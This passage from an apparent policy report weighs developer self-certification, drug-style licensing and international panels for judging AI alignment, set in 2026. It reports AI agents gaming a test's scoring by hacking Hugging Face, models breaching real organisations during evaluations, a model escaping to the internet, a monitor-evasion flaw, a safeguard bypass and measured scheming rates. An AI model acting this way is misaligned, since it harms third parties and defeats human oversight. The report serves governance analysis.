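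The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, including its thresholds, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has published eight versions of the policy since 2023, four of them in 2026. Some revision is unavoidable because the science is young. On 10 February 2026, for instance, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

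Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced fixed lists of safeguards for future models with a requirement for a strong argument that the risk is contained. The change probably reflects more honestly how little anyone knows, but it makes it harder for an outsider to show that Anthropic has broken a commitment.

Version 3.0 also dropped the company's most important promise, which was not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now holds that if one careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. It promises to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, and then only while it believes it has a significant lead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, points out that Anthropic could report an unacceptably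 high level of risk across the industry and still go ahead.

The argument about rivals is serious, and about five weeks later Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best. But others had relied on the old promise. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky defended the change in a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where a commenter recalled that almost every employee they had asked called the policy an explicit commitment and told them to hold the company to it. The people who make a promise like this have the most reason to revise it when it becomes hard to keep, which is also when it matters most.

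### Who decides at OpenAI

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

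In principle, outsiders have more leverage over OpenAI than over Anthropic, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and state attorneys general secured commitments from it when it restructured. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, argues that the nonprofit kept total control only over safety and security decisions, and is therefore accountable for how the company handled the Hugging Face break-in.

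OpenAI's framework had a gap in its coverage of alignment. According to The Decoder, the 2025 version tracked biological, chemical and cyber dangers and AI self-improvement, but treated sandbagging, self-replication and the bypassing of safety mechanisms as research topics because the tests for them were immature. OpenAI's formal verdicts therefore addressed models' capabilities much more than their inclinations. In May 2026 the company added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers released models and, in some cases, internal ones that might circumvent oversight.

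### Verdicts and incidents in 2026

Some months before July, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprinted New York Times investigation, reports that the executives added no new security measures and replied that testing had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time.

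OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR later investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mostly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

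The attack showed that OpenAI had been wrong to think it could safely run the tests as they were, and two of its employees had told it so. The model involved was unreleased, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so the attack didn't contradict any public verdict that a product was safe.

On 24 July Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and rated its alignment risk "very low". Six days later the company disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, in incidents going back to April. The models responsible were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, not Opus 5, so the breaches do not by themselves show that the rating was wrong. The evaluations were also set up incorrectly, which can cause a model told to attack a practice target to hit a real one.

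DT Next reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed attacks that their models carried out without the companies' knowledge. A developer's verdict on any model depends on noticing what its models do, and Anthropic was unaware of its models' attacks for a while.

On 22 September, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of its next major model, Opus 5.5, as "low", which sounds worse than its earlier rating of "very low". This is slight evidence of candour, because a company that cared only about reassuring customers would have repeated the earlier phrase. However, one official might read "low" as one in a hundred and another as one in ten thousand, and a government with a fixed risk threshold would need to know which figure Anthropic meant.

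Of the verdicts in this record, OpenAI's judgment of its own defences comes closest to a plain failure. On 18 August the company announced that it was tightening the isolation of its research systems. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed. By 28 August OpenAI was confident enough to restart its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The model may not have come from the restarted run, but OpenAI had just judged the containment of its research systems to be good enough.

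OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework that August as its new model, GPT-6 Astra, approached the Critical level for cyber capability. The company could have raised the threshold, but on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet it. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later with safeguards that it had itself judged sufficient.

Pachocki considered Astra better aligned than its predecessor. But Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that he also acknowledged Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. If so, the model's behaviour had improved while one of the main ways of checking it had become less reliable.

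### When developers held back

Developers have also refused to certify their own models, even when that meant pausing training or holding back a release. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company's August announcement that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and that its largest run would wait for more evidence of alignment. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models altogether. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

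The shelved release is the best evidence in the developers' favour. OpenAI ran a test, got a bad result and gave up a product, though nobody outside the company could have forced it to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, still listed the model among those the company was holding back.

The training pauses deserve somewhat less credit because they were short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the escape. OpenAI had used the time to test its own defences with teams of agents, and it fixed several previously unknown flaws they found. That was a sensible use of a pause, but a company willing to pause for two weeks to fix a known fault might not pause for two years over an unanswered question about alignment.

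OpenAI also decided for itself when each pause should end. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents.

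### Safety cases before training

On 28 September OpenAI proposed a more demanding procedure for its own training runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this goal an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make the case for an AI model as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

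*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI guidelines under which a second staff member would write a dissent report looking for weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team would have to respond. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head of research, any one of whom could veto the run. Training would stop automatically if nobody answered a high-priority alarm in time. The board's safety committee could see the documents, auditors would have enough access to check them, and OpenAI would publish what it learned from serious incidents.

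This is a clear improvement on an exchange of emails about release dates. Its main weakness is that the people with vetoes share the same employer, schedule and evidence, so one flawed safety case could mislead them all.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company. OpenAI has since filled part of that gap. By 18 November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. It also explained why it relies so heavily on isolating models during research, writing that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". A safety case based on isolation would get weaker as the model became better at escaping it.

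On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed shared thresholds and suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Pachocki accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains that models make by reasoning in steps. A developer that measured its own perplexity could decide both when it had reached a threshold and whether it was safe to pass it.

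### Money, rivals and dissent

Anthropic and OpenAI could both lose a lot of money by waiting. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, and Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion in late September. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November. A company with $65 billion in yearly revenue would lose about $1.6 billion if a three-month delay reduced its sales in that period by a tenth.

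Competition makes this worse, since a developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI wants common standards partly so that cautious companies don't fall behind. In September, Lehane, speaking for OpenAI, asked for mandatory national rules. These requests may be self-serving, because a large company can afford to comply with rules that would put a small one out of business. But people who don't trust themselves to hold back alone would also make them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the Trump administration both oppose a slowdown, so the pressure is unlikely to ease soon.

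Liability, by contrast, gives developers some reason for caution. A company can be sued for a break-in, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them, which should make its lawyers nervous about any announcement that alignment is solved. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than everything it owned, so the threat of damages deters developers much less from risking an enormous disaster than from risking a moderate one.

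Concern for reputation has probably done more so far. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in became public, although employees had warned it privately beforehand. Public pressure worked in this case because Hugging Face noticed the attack and reported it. A developer has less reason to fear for its reputation when nobody else would detect its mistake.

Staff can sometimes speak about what outsiders can't see. Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of playing with people's lives. David Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards, criticising its attitude to risk. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, wrote an open letter to board members and the company's safety bodies. They urged the company to keep its models' reasoning readable. Mediafax reports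 that they called their dismissal terrifying for remaining colleagues.

OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports the company's statement that an internal investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. Outsiders can't tell who is right. This is a problem for self-certification, because the value of a company's verdict depends on whether people who disagreed felt free to object, and the company holds most of the evidence on whether they did.

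### From a release to a claim about superintelligence

No developer has claimed to have solved alignment for superintelligence, so nobody can check how well any of them would judge such a claim. Even a long run of sound release decisions would give little reason to trust a company's judgment on this. By the 3/n rule, 30 releases without a catastrophe would only put the risk per release below about 10%. Most of those 30 models could not have caused a catastrophe even if they were misaligned, so their record would be almost no evidence about a system that could.

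Developers would also face stronger pressure than they ever have. The first to declare alignment solved could build the most valuable product in history, and it would expect a rival to do the same if it hesitated. In 2026, under much milder pressure, developers dismissed a warning to meet a deadline, dropped a pledge to pause and misjudged their own containment measures. They also published embarrassing incidents and shelved a major release. Their conduct wasn't reckless, but it was too unreliable to justify letting them make an irreversible decision alone.

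Two of OpenAI's decisions suggest that a developer's refusal should count for more than its approval. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it acted against its own interest on evidence that only it had, and a regulator would have had little reason to overrule it. When it approved a restart in August, it stood to gain from being right and was proved wrong within weeks. A government could reasonably treat a developer's refusal as enough to stop a system. If the developer approved the system, someone else would still need to examine it and have the legal power to refuse it.

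## The record of government licensing and approval

Governments have long had the power to refuse approval for new medicines and aircraft, and people who want licensing for AI most often use drug approval as their model. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until it has convinced the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and works.

### How a drug wins approval

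A drug company starts with laboratory and animal tests, then sends the FDA its plan for testing the drug on people. It can begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people and is meant to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and is meant to find signs that the drug works. Phase 3 typically involves several hundred to three thousand patients, and researchers usually assign them at random to get either the new drug or a placebo or existing treatment.

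Before a phase 3 trial begins, the company writes down what it will measure and how it will analyse the results. For a cancer drug, the main measure might be how long patients live. Without this rule, a company could measure twenty things and report whichever looked best. If the drug did nothing and each of twenty independent measures had a 2.5% chance of looking like a success, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did.

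The company then hands over its results. FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists go through the data, often repeating the company's analysis. Inspectors may visit the factory and the hospitals that ran the trials. The FDA then either approves the drug or tells the company what is missing. It can refuse without proving that the drug is dangerous.

After the FDA approves a drug, the company must still report side effects, and the agency can demand new warnings or withdraw its approval. This monitoring matters because trials are too small to reveal rare harms. By the 3/n rule, if 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none has a particular side effect, we can conclude only that the side effect probably affects fewer than one person in a thousand.

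### The reviewer who withheld approval

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. At the time, companies had to show that a drug was safe but not that it worked, and they could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

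Kelsey thought the safety evidence was thin and asked Merrell for more. She rejected each inadequate answer, and the 60 days started again each time. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage on thalidomide. She asked the company about it, and later asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Merrell contacted the agency about fifty times and complained to her superiors.

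In November 1961 a German paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Merrell withdrew its US application for the drug in March 1962.

Kelsey had not predicted the birth defects. She only had to see that the company hadn't shown the drug to be safe. This is the best reason to copy the system for AI, because an examiner who can't find a hidden flaw in a model could still refuse to approve it if the developer hadn't given good evidence that there was none.

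The case also shows two weaknesses in the law of the time. First, companies needed no approval to give out drugs for "research", and Merrell had given doctors more than two million thalidomide tablets this way. Partly as a result, at least 17 American children were born with defects linked to the drug. A licence that covered only the public release of an AI model would leave a similar gap, since developers use their models internally first. Second, a drug could go on sale if the FDA simply didn't object, so a less stubborn reviewer could have let thalidomide through by doing nothing. Congress changed this in 1962, requiring the FDA's explicit approval and proof from controlled trials that a drug works. The stricter rules have drawbacks too. Isakov and colleagues calculated that the FDA may be much too cautious about drugs for some deadly diseases.

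### Approval under a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees so that it could hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals began to bunch up in the weeks before those deadlines.

Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. Their odds of later needing the FDA's most serious kind of warning were 4.4 times as high. If companies withdrew 2% of the drugs approved at other times for safety reasons, the first figure would mean that they withdrew about 10% of those approved just before a deadline.

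The estimate is rough because withdrawals are rare. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 27.8, so in the same example the true share could be from under 3% to about 36%. Difficult drugs might also take longer to review and cause more problems afterwards, regardless of the deadline. FDA staff disputed the data, but a larger study that Carpenter led in 2012 again linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems.

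A reviewer short of time has a reason to approve, because the company will complain at once about a refusal, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. An AI regulator would face much greater time pressure than the FDA. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug ten months after accepting the application for review, whereas Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 60 days apart.

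### What Boeing did not tell its regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down, and the pilots couldn't regain control.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane but had delegated much of the work to Boeing. American law allows this because manufacturers have more engineers than the FAA and know their own designs better. Boeing employees examined parts of the plane on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

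*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of the flight-control software MCAS, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing kept assuming that pilots would react within four seconds, and did not tell the FAA about the test. In 2016 it made MCAS much more powerful, so that it could move the tail surface controlling the nose by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know did not learn of the change, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its employees had deceived those officials.

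Monitoring after approval also failed to prevent the second crash, which came less than five months after the first. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the problem was not fixed. It told pilots how to respond to a failure and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

When the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, it had every legal power it needed but lacked information that Boeing held, and Boeing wanted to avoid expensive new training for pilots. An AI regulator would probably depend on developers even more, because they employ most of the people who understand frontier models and have nearly all the evidence about how those models behave.

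### Licensing for AI and its critics

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early and influential proposal for licensing AI. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is released, and that such abilities spread quickly. They called for safety standards, for developers to register and report to the government, and for enforcement, possibly by requiring a licence to release or even train a frontier model. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

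Some newer proposals would license the company as well as the model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework, not yet a bill, under which an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, with reapproval every ten years. Its executives would certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems could be released only after their safety had been demonstrated in isolated government facilities.

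Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) set out the main objections to licensing AI in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They doubt that governments have the technical expertise to run a licensing system, and they note that experts haven't agreed on standards for a regulator to apply. They also worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its own regulator. Large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules and help write them, while start-ups and people who share their models freely may not be able to.

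A government can partly answer the first objection by paying experts well and demanding direct access to models, which would make it less dependent on the companies it regulates than the FAA was. But hiring experts can't solve the lack of standards. Kelsey could judge Merrell's application because pharmacologists already knew what a proper safety study looked like. Alignment researchers have no equivalent standard, so even a regulator that hired the best of them would have to invent its own test and defend it against developers who disagreed.

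The usual reply to concerns about regulatory capture is to license very few companies. Chris Lehane of OpenAI proposes limiting federal safety rules to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. He also argues that these laboratories already write most of the rules for themselves, and that public standards would reduce their power. Narrow rules would protect start-ups, but the regulator would deal with the same few companies year after year, which makes capture easier. The FDA's experience is a warning, since the deadlines that Carpenter studied were part of a deal in which the industry paid for its own reviewers. Even so, a regulator that companies influence somewhat is probably better placed to refuse a model than the company that hopes to sell it.

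### Powers that governments already have

The European Commission has the strongest general powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, examine a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

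A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so this isn't licensing. It does touch on alignment, because the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the law lists loss of control among the risks developers should assess, and the Commission can judge whether a developer has done so properly. If the Commission found an assessment adequate, it would still be far from certifying that the model was aligned.

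The main American review is weaker and doesn't cover alignment. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a classified process to measure how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order gives the government no power to refuse a model, and says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing.

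An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The law firm also notes that the order does not specify what happens to companies that don't take part. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, welcomed the voluntary approach but feared that officials could use their discretion against companies they were in dispute with, such as Anthropic. The White House denied wanting to oversee all new models, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026).

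Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted two of Anthropic's models anyway. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version for selected partners that had fewer safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that foreigners would need a licence to use either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls 18 days later.

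The government was worried about misuse. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says weaker models, including some from its competitors, could do the same. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. DW reports that the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included looking for and dealing with security problems.

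None of this tested whether Fable did what its developers intended or resisted human control. Bove (2026) quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That does not declare Fable aligned in the sense used in this report, because a model can suit a government's interests and still be misaligned.

The episode showed that the US government can use export law to stop a frontier model within hours, without the safeguards that make drug approval credible. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. At a July hearing described by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and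 that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to. Asked what would happen if a developer skipped the voluntary review, he replied that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal". Whether or not stopping Fable was right, the next developer can't learn from the decision what evidence would satisfy the government.

### Bills before Congress

Several bills would give the government clearer powers. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting one that would let it block unsafe models but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By early December, there were three stronger proposals, called MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE, that would leave stricter state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The table also includes a narrower bill on emergency shutdowns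 and a broader one from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

| Proposal | Who would examine models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval a developer needs for release |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
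| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block release and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody before release | Order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Pause advanced AI, then approve models one by one, and ban superintelligence |

The SAFE AI Act does most to avoid the FAA's mistake, because government evaluators would see models before companies used them, even internally. MONITOR and FRONTIER would depend on private verifiers, and the evidence from Gujarat suggests that their effectiveness would depend heavily on who chose and paid those verifiers. SAFE is the only one of the three that deals directly with AI improving itself. Officials could require companies to keep a specified level of human oversight, which could in effect ban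 fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once.

Whether SAFE would judge alignment depends on standards that officials haven't written. They could set standards for how a model behaves when it has a chance to escape control, or measure only whether it can help people build weapons. Measuring weapons help is much easier, and a regulator under pressure to publish something might start there and never set standards for behavior.

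The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, even though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test and used an unreleased model. By contrast, an early version of FRONTIER would have made large developers report catastrophic risks from internal use as well, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

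Sanders and Casar would halt the training of advanced models until the new department had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that their definition of superintelligence includes any AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, so it would cover a system with that ability even if the system had no inclination to use it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that the ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The ban would protect well against a false declaration of safety, but even a developer with perfect evidence of alignment would have no way to get such a system approved unless Congress changed the law.

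None of these proposals had become law by early December. Democrats will control Congress from January while a Republican president remains in office. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest but no certainty about what will pass or when.

### The safety case as an application

The usual suggestion is that an AI developer applying for a licence would submit a safety case. British regulators have used safety cases since 1965, when the nuclear industry adopted them. They suit new technologies because the applicant can choose its own argument instead of following a fixed checklist. This flexibility is also a weakness for a licensing system, because a developer could build its case around whichever evidence looked good. The FDA, by contrast, applies the same standard of proof to every drug company.

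In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases start with a finished model and justify its release on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues reply that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and that testing is only part of the argument. This fault may be fixable, since some AI researchers have begun to discuss earlier stages and OpenAI now wants safety documents before it continues a training run.

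They also warn against "paper safety", in which people treat a safety case as a form to fill in to approve what they have already decided to do. In 2006, for example, a Nimrod, a British military patrol plane, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, after engineers had spent years preparing a safety case for the fleet. An official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that a plane with such a long record must be safe. A developer whose earlier models had caused no disaster could easily make the same assumption.

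Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research goes further and doubts that safety cases are useful for AI at all. He thinks they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks from the start. Both could be right, because an engineer who lists dangers while building a system will probably learn more than one who writes a persuasive document at the end, but a company applying for permission will always be tempted to write the persuasive document.

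A more basic difficulty is deciding which dangers an application must cover. Some researchers count only harms above a threshold, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal counts as a danger only when it causes harm on that scale, and who gets to decide. If a regulator asked only about mass casualties, a model that quietly misled its users could be approved without anyone checking its honesty.

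British regulators require companies to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that a company can stop when further safety would cost grossly more than it was worth. Feakins and colleagues note that this reasoning is hard to apply to human extinction, because even a negligible chance of it seems to outweigh any cost. A regulator who took this literally would never approve a superintelligence, so approving one would require the regulator to say openly how much risk of extinction was acceptable, which no drug regulator has had to do.

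Their worked example shows how evidence from design, testing and monitoring would fit together for deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. An engineer can do that with a chemical leak because a smaller leak is less dangerous. With scheming, the regulator would first need to know whether the model had become more honest or just better at hiding. The regulator can't determine that from the structure of the argument.

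### The missing trial and the missing recall

Nobody has designed a trial for alignment comparable to the trials used to approve drugs. Drug approval works as well as it does because companies and regulators largely agree on what a good trial is. They can define success in advance and compare patients who got the drug with patients who didn't, and a drug can't detect that it is being tested.

A regulator could still copy the rule that companies must specify their trials in advance. Before training a model, a developer could file a list of the tests it would run and the results that would stop a release. This would prevent the developer from repeating a test until the model passed, or deciding afterwards that a bad score didn't matter. The rule would cost very little and would help even while experts disagreed about which tests were best.

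Monitoring after approval is harder to copy. Drug regulators can approve a medicine after studying a few thousand people because they expect to learn about rarer harms from later patients. Some of those patients suffer, but the rest can stop taking the drug. The same approach could work for today's AI models if developers reported incidents honestly and the government could order them to withdraw a model. With a misaligned superintelligence, the first clear sign of trouble might be that people could no longer switch it off, so a regulator would have to judge it correctly before release.

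## International scientific panels and inspection agencies

A national regulator could refuse to approve a misaligned superintelligence and still fail to protect anyone, because a developer in another country could build one. People who want a body that covers every country usually propose either a scientific panel or an inspection agency. A scientific panel reviews the evidence and reports what experts conclude from it, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. An inspection agency sends inspectors and rules on whether a country has kept its commitments, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear material.

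An international scientific panel might be able to say whether alignment is solved, but it has no power to stop anyone. An inspection agency can at least start the process that leads to sanctions, though it works best when its inspectors have something to count or weigh.

### How the climate panel chooses its words

The IPCC has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Scientists nominated by governments and observer organisations spend several years assessing published studies. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts, and the authors have to respond. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments.

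The authors describe uncertainty in fixed terms. They rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", depending on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. If they can also put a probability on the finding, they use a second scale, which includes these terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
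| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

This is clearly better than a developer rating its own risk as "low", because an official can look up what the words mean. But if a panel called it "very unlikely" that alignment was unsolved, the probability could be anything up to 10%, and a government with a 5% threshold would not know whether to act. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues also found that people read such phrases as closer to even odds than the IPCC intends, though printing the numbers beside the words helps.

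IPCC authors give a probability only when they have good grounds for one. A panel that applied these rules honestly to alignment for superintelligence would probably have to report low confidence and give no number.

Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus, while the authors check that each sentence still fits the full report. One or two delegations can hold up a sentence for hours. The draft discussed in Madrid in 1995 said the evidence suggested an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected, and the word was changed to "discernible". In Berlin in 2014, governments cut figures that broke down emissions by countries' income levels. Robert Stavins, an economist who had led work on one chapter, complained that the result was a summary *by* policymakers. The figures stayed in the full report, which governments accept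 without editing each line.

### Whether this makes it cautious or slow

The IPCC is slow. In 1990 it reported that scientists were unlikely to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or more. It called human activity the "likely" main cause of recent warming in 2001, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal". Some of that 31-year delay was unavoidable, because the climate had to change enough to measure. But full assessments also come out five to eight years apart. An eight-year assessment of AI that began in 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, would not be finished until 2027.

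The evidence on whether scientific panels are too cautious is mixed. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Their best example is sea level, which satellites showed rising by about 3.2 millimetres a year from 1993, while the IPCC's best estimate in 2001 was about 2. The IPCC's 2007 report left a possible speed-up in ice-sheet flow out of its main projections because its authors thought they understood it too poorly to give numbers. But the panel's temperature projections have been fairly accurate, and the 2007 report wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, an error that overstated the danger and got through every round of review.

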